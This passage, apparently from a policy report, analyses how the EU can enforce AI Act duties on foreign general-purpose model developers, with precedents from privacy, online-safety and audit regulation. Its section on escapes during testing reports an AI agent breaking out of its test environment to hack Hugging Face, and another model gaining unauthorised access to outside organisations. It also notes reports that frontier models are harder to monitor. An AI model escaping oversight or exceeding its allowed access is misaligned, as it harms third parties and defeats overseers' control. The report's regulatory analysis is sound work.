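- evaluate the model with standardised methods and up-to-date tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- record serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay;
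- protect both the model and the machines that hold it against theft and misuse.

Much of this work happens outside Europe and before any European has used the model. The Commission counts a model's life from the start of its main training run, and expects providers to assess and reduce risk throughout that life. A lab in California or Hangzhou that plans to sell in Europe therefore has to secure its home data centres to a standard the Commission considers adequate. American securities law requires less of foreign brokers in this respect, because it mostly leaves an exempt broker's business outside the United States to the broker's home regulator.

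The lab must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the 10^25 threshold. Because developers allocate computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. Notice can therefore be due months before the model exists. The lab must give its estimate to two significant figures and explain how it calculated the figure.

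A lab can argue that its model does not belong in the class despite crossing the threshold. The legal test is whether the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission accepts that this level will rise over time. The argument might suit a lab whose models trail the leaders by several months. The lab has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark results, and the added duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason for exemption because, in its view, a dangerous model still presents the underlying risk even with good safeguards.

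A lab cannot avoid the added duties by failing to notify the Commission, which can still designate the model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold that has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientific experts.

### The authorised representative

Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to have a representative in the EU who can answer for the model. EU law often requires such a representative. Friedl, in a note for the law firm Taylor Wessing, lists the EU's rules on personal data, online services, cybersecurity and medical devices as other examples. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints the full article in *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*.

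The lab must appoint the representative by written mandate before it places the model on the market. The representative must be established in the EU and must, on request, give the AI Office a copy of the mandate in an official EU language. The lab must also enable the representative to do its job, which in practice means giving it access to the lab's files.

The representative then has to verify that the lab has written the technical documentation and met all its duties under Article 53 and, for a model with systemic risk, Article 55. Friedl notes that this can require access to many kinds of internal documents. It may also require considerable expertise, because judging whether the lab's adversarial testing was good enough takes a specialist, even though confirming that a test report exists does not. Article 54 does not specify how thoroughly the representative must check.

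The representative must keep a copy of the technical documentation and the lab's contact details available to the authorities for ten years after the model reaches the market. If the AI Office makes a reasoned request, the representative must supply whatever is needed to demonstrate compliance. It must also cooperate with any action the authorities take over the model, even when the model is part of another company's product. The AI Office can write to the representative instead of the lab on any question of compliance, so a lab can't delay an inquiry by ignoring the Office's letters.

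If the representative believes or "has reason to consider" that the lab is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. The lab chooses the representative and presumably pays it, which gives the representative an incentive not to look too closely. Under the "has reason to consider" wording, a representative that has seen clear evidence of a breach must end the mandate even if it hasn't concluded that the lab is breaking the Act.

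When the representative resigns, the AI Office gets an early warning of a possible breach but loses its local contact. The mandate also requires the representative to keep the documents, and Article 54 does not specify what happens to the copies once the mandate ends. The AI Office would be wise to ask for them as soon as it hears of a resignation.

### Whether the representative can be fined

The Act contains no express fine for a representative that neglects its duties under Article 54, which covers general-purpose models. Friedl writes that representatives may be fined, citing Article 99(4)(b), which allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But that provision covers representatives appointed under Article 22, the parallel article for high-risk AI systems such as software that screens job applicants, and does not mention Article 54. The Commission's power to fine over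 general-purpose models comes from Article 101, which is directed at providers.

Another clause, Article 99(1), leaves some room for doubt because it requires EU member states to set penalties for "any infringement of this Regulation by operators", and the Act's definition of an operator includes authorised representatives. Ireland, for example, might try to use this against a representative in Dublin that had ignored obvious violations. The representative would reply that, under the Act, only the Commission can enforce the model rules. That is probably the stronger argument, but only a court can settle the question.

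### Representative and chaperone compared

An Article 54 representative has a much smaller role than a chaperone, which must be a registered FINRA member and is responsible for the records and money for every trade. Article 54 sets no capital, licensing or competence requirements for a representative, so a small consultancy could serve as one. The representative also has no part in sales and need not process any payments or requests, however many Europeans the lab signs up.

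The representative's task is wider in one respect, however, because it must verify that the foreign lab has met every duty in Articles 53 and 55, including those that concern work in laboratories and data centres on another continent. The SEC dropped a similar expectation of chaperones after the industry objected, and the objection seems at least as strong here.

A chaperone that fails in its duties risks expulsion from FINRA, while the representative might lose a client and some of its reputation. The EU has given the representative the more important judgement even though it has less to lose, so the value of the arrangement depends heavily on how conscientious the representative is.

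### A Canadian lab and a German customer

Suppose a lab in Toronto with no European office is preparing a closed model that it wants to sell worldwide. It plans a model with 200 billion parameters, and will train it on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers often estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

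This is more than twice the threshold for presumed systemic risk, so the lab has to notify the Commission within two weeks of making the estimate, before training begins.

During training, the lab writes its technical documentation, secures its servers and tests the model for dangerous capabilities. Before launch, it signs a mandate with a compliance firm in Dublin, gives that firm the documentation and evidence of its tests, and publishes the summary of its training data.

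A machine-tool maker in Munich then finds the Toronto lab's website, enters its card details and starts sending requests to the model. The lab has to meet every duty in Articles 53, 54 and 55, even though it never contacted anyone in Germany.

The Munich company uses the model in an assistant that helps technicians repair its machines. It receives the lab's documents for downstream companies and is responsible for the assistant under the Act's rules on AI systems. The company would become a provider of the model only if it retrained the model with more than about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, far more compute than a machine-tool maker is likely to use.

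A year later, the AI Office asks the Dublin firm for the lab's evaluation results on a new version. The firm discovers that the lab skipped the adversarial testing to meet a launch date. The firm must resign and tell the AI Office why, and the AI Office can then pursue the lab directly.

If the lab had trained a model a tenth of that size on the same data, it would have used 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The lab would still have needed the Dublin firm, the two sets of documents, the copyright policy and the public summary, but it would not have had to notify the Commission or carry out the Article 55 tests unless the Commission designated the model.

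### The Code of Practice

The AI Act puts the Toronto lab under a public regulator but does not require it to join any organization, and the Act creates no industry body with members, dues and elections. The nearest equivalent is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures that developers can use to show they comply with Articles 53 and 55. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, academics and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

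The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is the most intrusive and applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines one of the chapter's commitments, which governs a company's internal organisation. A signatory must decide who within the company oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. It must give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power, and it must promote a "healthy risk culture". Much of this is similar to what FINRA examiners check.

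According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a provider joins the Code simply by having a senior executive fill in a form and email it to the AI Office. By signing, the provider signals that it intends to follow the Code, whereas a firm that applies to FINRA agrees to accept its sanctions. Signatories have set up a taskforce to help them apply the Code consistently, but the AI Office chairs it, and enforcement remains with the Commission.

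In return, the Commission simplifies its oversight of signatories by concentrating on whether they follow the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. During the first year, it also treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented every commitment. That leniency ended on August 2, 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on that date. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that by November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about safety incidents.

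Signing the Code does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies with the Act. Developers gain that presumption by following harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that meets such a standard is presumed to satisfy the duties it covers, and a regulator that disagrees has to rebut the presumption. The preamble to the July 2026 amendments states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". For the same reason, the amendments removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through a binding implementing act. Article 53(4) also lets developers rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is available.

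### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that the first group of signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in August 2025, comprised 26 companies. An earlier version of the European Commission's list had 28 full signatories, but the version on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in September 2026 had 21. Eight names had been dropped, none of them a frontier lab, and one had been added. The current list includes Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

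Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list of signatories. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign. The Commission cautions that new signatures can take time to appear, but the Code had been open for more than a year by the date of the list.

The EU has a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which Meta did sign, along with about 190 other organisations. The Chinese model developers again did not sign, and the computer maker Lenovo was the only Chinese-funded company that 虎嗅网 named among the signatories.

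A developer that does not sign the Code for general-purpose models must still meet all its duties under the Act. It has to work out how to do so itself, compare its practices with the legal requirements, and persuade the Commission that its methods are adequate. Paul, Weiss warns that the developer may also receive more requests for information and for access to test its models. Bertuzzi reported that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That overstates the legal position, since Meta refused and kept its right to sell in Europe. But a lab that expects more questions from the AI Office if it doesn't sign has a practical reason to sign, and the Commission designed the Code to give labs such a reason.

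## Enforcing rules against a developer with no local presence

A developer might refuse to sign the Code and then ignore the AI Office's questions. International lawyers separate a country's power to make rules from its power to enforce them. A country may often regulate conduct abroad that affects people at home, as the EU does through the AI Act. But its officials can search offices, seize money and shut down servers only on their own territory, unless another government agrees to help. If a lab has no office, staff or bank account in the EU, the Commission may have trouble punishing it even for a clear breach.

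### Questions and access to the model

According to the European Commission's FAQ answer *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", but if dialogue is not enough, it may use the formal powers it gained on August 2, 2026.

The first formal power is to request information. The European Commission's *Article 91* text lets the Commission demand the documents that a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The provider or its representative must reply. The provider's lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible for any errors.

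Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the power to request information as the foundation of the AI Office's other powers, since the Office can't judge a lab's compliance without reliable information about its models. But this power depends on the lab's cooperation, because staff outside the EU have to send the files. A representative in the EU would hold a copy of the technical documentation, but a lab that intends to ignore the Act probably won't have appointed one.

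If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* text also allows tests to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can request access through an API or other means, including the source code, and outside experts can run the tests on its behalf.

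The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, describes how far that access can go. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, for the infrastructure that hosts it, and for the ability to inspect and change the state of the system during a test. It can ask for as much access as the lab gives its own employees, or more. It can set a minimum speed for the connection and make the lab switch off any logs that would record what the testers did. (A lab that could read the test questions might prepare its next model for them.)

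None of this works on a closed model without the lab's help. The AI Office could buy an ordinary subscription and test what customers see, but it could test the model only with the lab's safeguards in place, and the lab could close the account. Open weights are an exception, because the Office can download them and run its own tests. Even then it would learn little about how the lab trained the model or guards its servers.

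A Chinese lab might also say that its government forbids it to hand over weights. 虎嗅网 raises the related worry that Chinese labs pursuing the European market could run into Chinese limits on sending frontier weights abroad.

### Orders to take a model off the market

*Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. A provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid such a request by offering its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

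The Commission can order a lab to reduce a risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has given it "serious and substantiated concern". A lab that refuses to let the AI Office evaluate its model therefore blocks the usual route to such an order. The lab gains little, because the Commission can punish the refusal, and Article 93 does not require an evaluation before the Commission orders a model withdrawn from the market.

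The July rules added a power for the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission can use this power if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and it needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act.

Both powers are directed at the provider. The Commission can decide on a withdrawal by itself, but the lab has to carry it out. Neither Article 93 nor the interim-measures rule mentions the hosts, app stores or internet providers that could cut off a lab that refuses.

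The AI Act applies EU market surveillance law to finished AI systems such as chatbots. Under that law, if a product poses a serious risk and nothing else works, the authorities can require online services to restrict access to the website that offers it. This power might support an order restricting access to a lab's own chatbot. It would be a weaker basis for removing the underlying model from Amazon's cloud, because the Act deals with models in a separate chapter.

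### Fines and their collection

*Article 101* of the Act lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine if the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, failed to answer a request for information or answered it misleadingly, refused access for an evaluation, or refused a measure under Article 93.

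A fine is the only power the Commission can use from start to finish without hearing from the lab. The Commission sends the lab its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages. If the lab doesn't respond, the Commission can go ahead. The lab can ask the Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, but the Court can also increase it.

The Commission may struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no assets in the EU. The EU treaties make Commission fines enforceable through member states' courts, so a court in Frankfurt could seize a lab's bank balance there, or money that a German customer owes it. To collect outside the EU, the Commission would need a foreign court. American courts have traditionally refused to collect other countries' fines, and it's hard to imagine a Chinese court collecting one from DeepSeek.

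Long time limits help the Commission somewhat. It has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine, and each formal step, even a request for information, restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. Once the fine is final, it has five years to collect, and attempts to collect restart that period too. The Commission could therefore still collect an unpaid 2027 fine from a lab that opened a Paris office in 2031.

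### The first requests for information

The AI Office used the first of these powers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it became available. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports that more than 30 companies worldwide received requests.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, explained in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the questions fell into two groups. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. They had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to describe their digital and physical security, in particular how they would stop people or an AI from stealing a model. The Commission asked them how much access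 they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It skipped some providers because it had already been in close contact with them.

The AI Office headed the letters "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office, warned in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than their heading suggested. The firm had found the Office's approach very cooperative until August. In the new letters, the Office assumed that providers had already checked which category their models fall into, written their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

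The word "simple" may have a legal meaning. Under EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request without risking a fine, as long as it doesn't mislead. The Commission then has to issue a formal decision to compel an answer. Article 91 doesn't distinguish between simple requests and formal decisions, but Euractiv describes a similar sequence, in which the Commission sends a second request if the first goes unanswered and can then fine the company for not answering.

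Virkkunen did not say which companies had received the letters, so it isn't publicly known whether any Chinese developer received one or replied. Some probably received one, since none of the four main Chinese labs has signed the Code and the copyright letters went to companies that had disclosed too little. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Virkkunen also told the Act's scientific panel on October 9 that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. That description could include Moonshot, but it would also fit a list of only American, Canadian and French companies.

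If a Chinese lab did not respond to the Commission, that would be the first real test of these powers, and the Commission might have little reason to publicise it before deciding what to do next.

### Escapes during testing

The best-known requests for information went to two companies that do answer. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In a separate incident that summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both labs voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which the Office found insufficient. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on October 9 that the Commission had demanded information from both.

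Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made public a dispute over whether the Commission had the power to ask about the incidents. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to testing. Scannell thinks its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from a test.

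An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU.

Scannell's reading seems to fit the Act's wording better, because an escape hardly counts as placing a model on the market. The Commission can cite the duty to manage risks from a model's development as well as its use, but that duty applies only if the lab is already a provider of that model. The Court of Justice may have to decide. If it agrees with Scannell, the Act would not cover a foreign lab's unreleased models, even when one breaks into a European company.

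In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the labs had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

Every step the Commission had made public by early December 2026 was a request for information. Three civil society groups, with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to follow these requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to check what labs declare about their computing power and test results.

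That would take staff, and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees work on AI safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, has complained that enforcement is not at the level it should be. OpenAI and Anthropic have European customers and offices to protect, so the AI Office can expect them to reply even while their lawyers object. Privacy and internet law provide better evidence of how firms behave when they refuse to accept a foreign regulator at all.

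### Clearview and 4chan

Clearview AI, a New York company, copies photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. European data protection authorities decided that it had no right to use Europeans' faces this way. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not obeyed its order to stop, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in September 2024, bringing the total to €95.7 million.

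Clearview responded to the Dutch fine by saying that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. The privacy group noyb, which filed a criminal complaint against the company in Austria in October 2025, said that Clearview had ignored the European authorities. The Dutch authority has looked into holding the company's directors personally liable, which might worry directors who want to travel to the Netherlands.

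In Britain, Clearview did contest its fine of £7.5 million, which the Information Commissioner imposed in May 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in October 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement agencies, whose work it held was outside the scope of the data protection law. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling on October 7, 2025. It held that having foreign governments as clients does not exempt a private company from the law, and that Clearview's work was related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal.

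The ruling is legally valuable to regulators because it confirms that a company with no British office or customers can still fall under British rules. But it did not bring in any money, and even after a final victory the Commissioner would still have to enforce the fine against a company in New York.

Clearview behaved differently where courts could reach it. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit in Illinois by agreeing not to sell its face database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved another settlement. Clearview had little cash, so the settlement gave the people in its database a stake of about 23% in the company, worth roughly $52 million.

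The American message board 4chan has treated Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, much as Clearview treated the Dutch regulator. Britain's Online Safety Act applies to sites with users in Britain, wherever their owners are. Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of the risk of illegal content and for its worldwide revenue, but 4chan provided neither. On October 13, 2025, Ofcom fined the site £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. In March 2026 it fined the site another £520,000, mostly for failing to check users' ages.

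4chan refused to pay. It had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington in August 2025, arguing that the regulator's demands have no force in the United States and violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. 4chan is paying lawyers to dispute the fines, but it has no UK bank account that Ofcom could seize.

Ofcom can ask a British court to order payment firms and advertisers to stop working with a site, or to order internet providers and app stores to block it. The AI Act gives the Commission no such power over models. Ofcom had not asked for such an order when it issued the October fine. Blocking a whole message board over an unanswered letter would be drastic, and a court would want to know why nothing milder would work.

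### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

On January 28, 2025, as DeepSeek's chatbot was becoming popular worldwide, the Italian data protection authority asked two DeepSeek companies what personal data they collected, where they kept it and how they used it to train their models. By the next day the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority called this answer wholly insufficient, and on January 30 it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

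The order had only a partial effect. New users couldn't get the app, but DeepSeek's website still worked from Italy, according to press reports at the time. The authority had ordered DeepSeek to stop but relied on the company to comply.

The same authority had more success with OpenAI, which also had no office in the EU when the authority restricted ChatGPT in March 2023. OpenAI blocked users in Italy, improved its privacy notices, added an age check and reopened the service within a month. OpenAI was planning a large European business, whereas DeepSeek was giving its app away and earned little or nothing from users in Italy.

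DeepSeek later reached an agreement with another Italian regulator, the competition authority, which had opened a case in June 2025 because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers might be false. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. These commitments were easy to make, whereas the data authority had asked about where DeepSeek keeps its data and how it trains its models.

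In South Korea, DeepSeek cooperated within weeks. The privacy regulator there began asking questions at the end of January 2025. DeepSeek appointed a local agent on February 10 and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. On February 15, it suspended new downloads at the regulator's suggestion, though existing users could still use the service. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on April 28. South Korea offered a quick and fairly clear way back into the market, which may partly explain why DeepSeek cooperated there.

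Korea has since made the local agent a general requirement for large foreign AI firms. Under its AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, a foreign AI company with no Korean address must appoint a domestic agent if it passes any of three thresholds: worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), AI service sales of 10 billion won, or an average of one million daily users in Korea. Officials expected the rule to cover only a few companies at first, such as OpenAI and Google. The EU, by contrast, requires every foreign provider to appoint a representative, except providers of some open-source models.

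The Korean agent reports to the ministry on the company's safety measures for its most powerful models, and the law treats an agent's violation as the company's own. That avoids the European uncertainty over whether anyone can fine a representative. However, the maximum fine for failing to appoint an agent is 30 million won, or 0.003% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A company that appoints an agent presumably does so to stay on good terms with the Korean government.

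### Brazil's suspension of X

Brazil punished refusal much more severely. In 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, ordered the social network X to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X refused some of the orders. On August 17 it closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative there. On August 28 Moraes gave the company 24 hours to name a new representative. X let the deadline pass, and on August 30 Moraes suspended it throughout the country.

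The order went to the companies that connected Brazilians to X. The telecoms regulator passed it on to some 20,000 internet providers. Anyone who reached X through a virtual private network (VPN), software that disguises a user's location, faced a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000. Moraes first told Apple and Google to remove VPN apps too, then dropped that part of the order.

Moraes also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company controlled, like X, by Elon Musk. Starlink said it would not block X while its money was frozen, but within days it agreed to do so. On September 13 the court took 18.35 million reais, about $3.3 million, from the two companies' accounts to pay X's fines.

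X briefly became reachable again in mid-September, when it began routing its traffic through the network company Cloudflare and the internet providers' blocks stopped working. Cloudflare helped the regulator separate X's traffic from other customers' traffic, and Moraes fined X another 5 million reais for each day it had been back.

By then X had started to give in. It appointed a representative, blocked the accounts and paid 28.6 million reais (about $5.2 million) in fines. Moraes lifted the suspension on October 8, after 39 days.

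These methods harmed third parties. Starlink, a separate company with shareholders of its own, paid X's debts, and Brazilians who had broken no rule lost a service that had about 20 million users in the country. An American agency that tried the same thing would face strong First Amendment objections, as well as objections from the companies whose property it took. But X is the only firm in these cases that openly defied a regulator and then paid its fines in full and did what the regulator had asked.

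### What the regulators could reach

Brazil could take X's money because it was in Brazilian banks, but Clearview and 4chan kept nothing in the countries that fined them. Chinese AI labs differ in how much they have in Europe. Alibaba runs data centres in Frankfurt and sells to European shoppers through AliExpress, so the Commission could probably find something to seize if it fined the company over Qwen. DeepSeek seems to have much less in Europe. Moonshot is somewhere in between. If Amazon's European business owes Moonshot part of its income from K3, a court in the EU might be able to intercept the money.

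The prospect of future revenue can lead a developer to comply even when a regulator has nothing to seize. X came back to Brazil because it wanted one of its largest audiences, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT to get back into Italy. 4chan had British visitors but apparently not enough British income to make obeying Ofcom worthwhile, and Clearview had no European customers to lose. A regulator can do little to make its market more valuable to a developer, but it can ask for less. DeepSeek agreed with the Italian competition authority to give users clearer warnings, even though it had earlier refused to accept the data authority's jurisdiction.

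Most intermediaries, the companies that carry, host or take payment for the service, have local offices and assets, so a government can order them to stop even when the foreign firm doesn't respond. Brazil's internet providers, for example, had no reason to risk their licences for X. The government needs a legal power to give such an order, and a request may not be enough. In June 2025, the Berlin data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content. EU law required the two companies only to review the report and decide for themselves whether to remove the app.

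Some routes are also easier to close than others. Removing an app from a store stops new downloads but leaves the website available. If the website is blocked, people can still reach it through a VPN, which ordinary users may not bother with but a determined software company will. A host such as Amazon can switch off a model for all its European customers at once, and it won't risk its large European business for one Chinese model.

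A local representative adds less than the Brazilian case might suggest. Moraes wanted one because Brazilian courts could hold that person responsible, which is also why X had closed its office. If a developer will not cooperate, its representative gives the regulator little more than an address. A representative is most useful when the developer wants to keep selling in the country, because it then has a reason to answer the regulator's questions and someone to receive them.

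## Foreign audit firms and the American audit regulator

Clearview, 4chan and X each chose whether to obey a foreign regulator. A Chinese AI lab, however, might want to cooperate with an American enforcer but be unable to because its own government forbids it. American regulators had this problem for years with the Chinese accountants who audit companies listed in New York. The Chinese government let American inspectors in in 2022, after Congress had threatened to remove those companies from American markets. This episode is the closest precedent for binding firms to a private American enforcer when their own government objects.

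### A private regulator without members

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Until then, American auditors had largely policed themselves, with firms reviewing one another's work. The U.S. Code's *Commission rules and enforcement* and the sections after it make the PCAOB a nonprofit corporation and state that it is not a government agency. The board registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and punishes violations.

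The SEC approves the PCAOB's rules by almost the same procedure it uses for FINRA's, and it can review the PCAOB's penalties. But the PCAOB is not strictly an SRO, because the audit industry neither runs it nor pays most of its costs. Audit firms are not members and have no vote. The SEC appoints all five board members, who work full time and may not share in any audit firm's profits. Exactly two of the five must be, or have been, certified public accountants. Most of the PCAOB's money comes from fees on listed companies and broker-dealers.

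Although the PCAOB has private status, the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government for constitutional purposes in 2010 and struck down a rule that let the SEC remove board members only for good cause.

Foreign and American audit firms alike have to follow the PCAOB's rules without having a vote. This equal treatment avoids a difficulty that an AI SRO would face if American labs sat on its board and Chinese labs did not.

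### How the law reaches an auditor in Shanghai

Section 102 of Sarbanes-Oxley makes it unlawful for an unregistered firm to prepare, help prepare or issue an audit report on a company subject to American securities law. To register, a firm must agree to provide any documents or testimony the PCAOB requests for its work. It must also get the same agreement from its accountants and accept that its registration depends on continued cooperation. The PCAOB inspects a registered firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 of these companies, and normally at least once every three years if it audits fewer.

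Section 106 applies all this to foreign firms as it does to American ones, but the trigger is less direct than it is for brokers. An auditor in Shanghai that has never had an American customer still comes under American law if its client, perhaps a retailer in Hangzhou, has sold shares to Americans.

Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign public accounting firms*, registering with the PCAOB does not by itself expose a foreign firm to American courts, except in disputes with the board.

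Section 106 also covers firms that never sign an audit report. A New York firm might sign the report on a company whose factories are all in Guangdong and leave most of the checking to a Chinese firm. The PCAOB can require the Chinese firm to register if it plays a "substantial role", which the PCAOB's rules set at roughly a fifth of the work. Even below that level, if the New York firm relies on material work by the Chinese firm, the Chinese firm must produce its work papers (its record of what it checked and found) when the SEC or the PCAOB asks. It must also name an agent in the United States to receive such requests.

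The New York firm, too, must produce the Chinese firm's papers if asked, and it must get the Chinese firm to agree to this before relying on its work. American firms can also be penalized for supervising such work badly. PCAOB's *All Auditor Updates* lists a December 2025 penalty against an American firm whose violations included failing to supervise an unregistered firm in China.

The law also allows for diplomacy. The SEC and the PCAOB can exempt foreign firms from particular rules, and their staff can agree to receive documents through a foreign regulator.

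### Why China refused

Most countries reached agreements with American regulators on audit oversight after 2002. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) calls China an outlier and notes that in 2009 China's securities regulator restricted American access to audit documents, citing national security. Audit work papers can contain contracts, customer records and correspondence with ministries, and some of the Chinese companies listed in New York were state-owned oil and telecoms groups. Beijing also believed that inspections by foreign officials on Chinese territory infringed its sovereignty.

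Talks did not settle the matter. When an American delegation met Chinese officials in 2011, the PCAOB's chairman said in a news release, reported in the Journal of Accountancy, that the meeting began "accelerated efforts" towards a solution. Ten years later the PCAOB still could not fully inspect firms in China and Hong Kong. Accounting Today's *PCAOB says it can’t inspect firms in China, Hong Kong* reports that Chinese authorities said the PCAOB could get audit papers through cooperative agreements, but then routinely obstructed it.

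In 2012 the SEC brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the four largest international accounting networks, along with a fifth firm, for withholding work papers on clients it was investigating. An SEC judge ordered a six-month suspension for the four affiliates in January 2014. They appealed, and settled a year later for $500,000 each. The firms argued that Chinese law forbade them to hand over the papers. A larger fine would probably not have changed their minds, since the Chinese government could close their offices and arrest their partners.

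The PCAOB had a stronger sanction, since the U.S. Code lets it revoke the registration of a firm that refuses to cooperate with an investigation. But revoking the registration of every Chinese firm would have left their clients with no local auditor who could lawfully sign their accounts, and would also have hurt the clients' American shareholders. That is probably why the PCAOB held back. As long as revocation was optional, Beijing could reasonably expect the Americans not to use it.

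### The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that it had invented about $300 million of sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act (HFCAA) that December. It works in steps:

1. The PCAOB determines whether a position taken by a foreign authority prevents it from completely inspecting or investigating audit firms in a foreign jurisdiction.
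2. The SEC identifies the listed companies that used those firms. Each year in which a company does so counts as a "non-inspection year".
3. After three such years in a row, the SEC must ban trading in the company's securities, both on American stock exchanges and in the "over-the-counter" trading that takes place outside them.

The SEC must take the last step, so the Act replaced a penalty that regulators had been reluctant to use with one that would take effect on a known date.

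A banned company can return by hiring an auditor that the PCAOB has inspected. If it then has another non-inspection year, the ban comes back for at least five years. Affected companies must document that the foreign government does not own or control them. Foreign companies must also disclose the share of their stock that government bodies hold and name any Chinese Communist Party officials on their boards.

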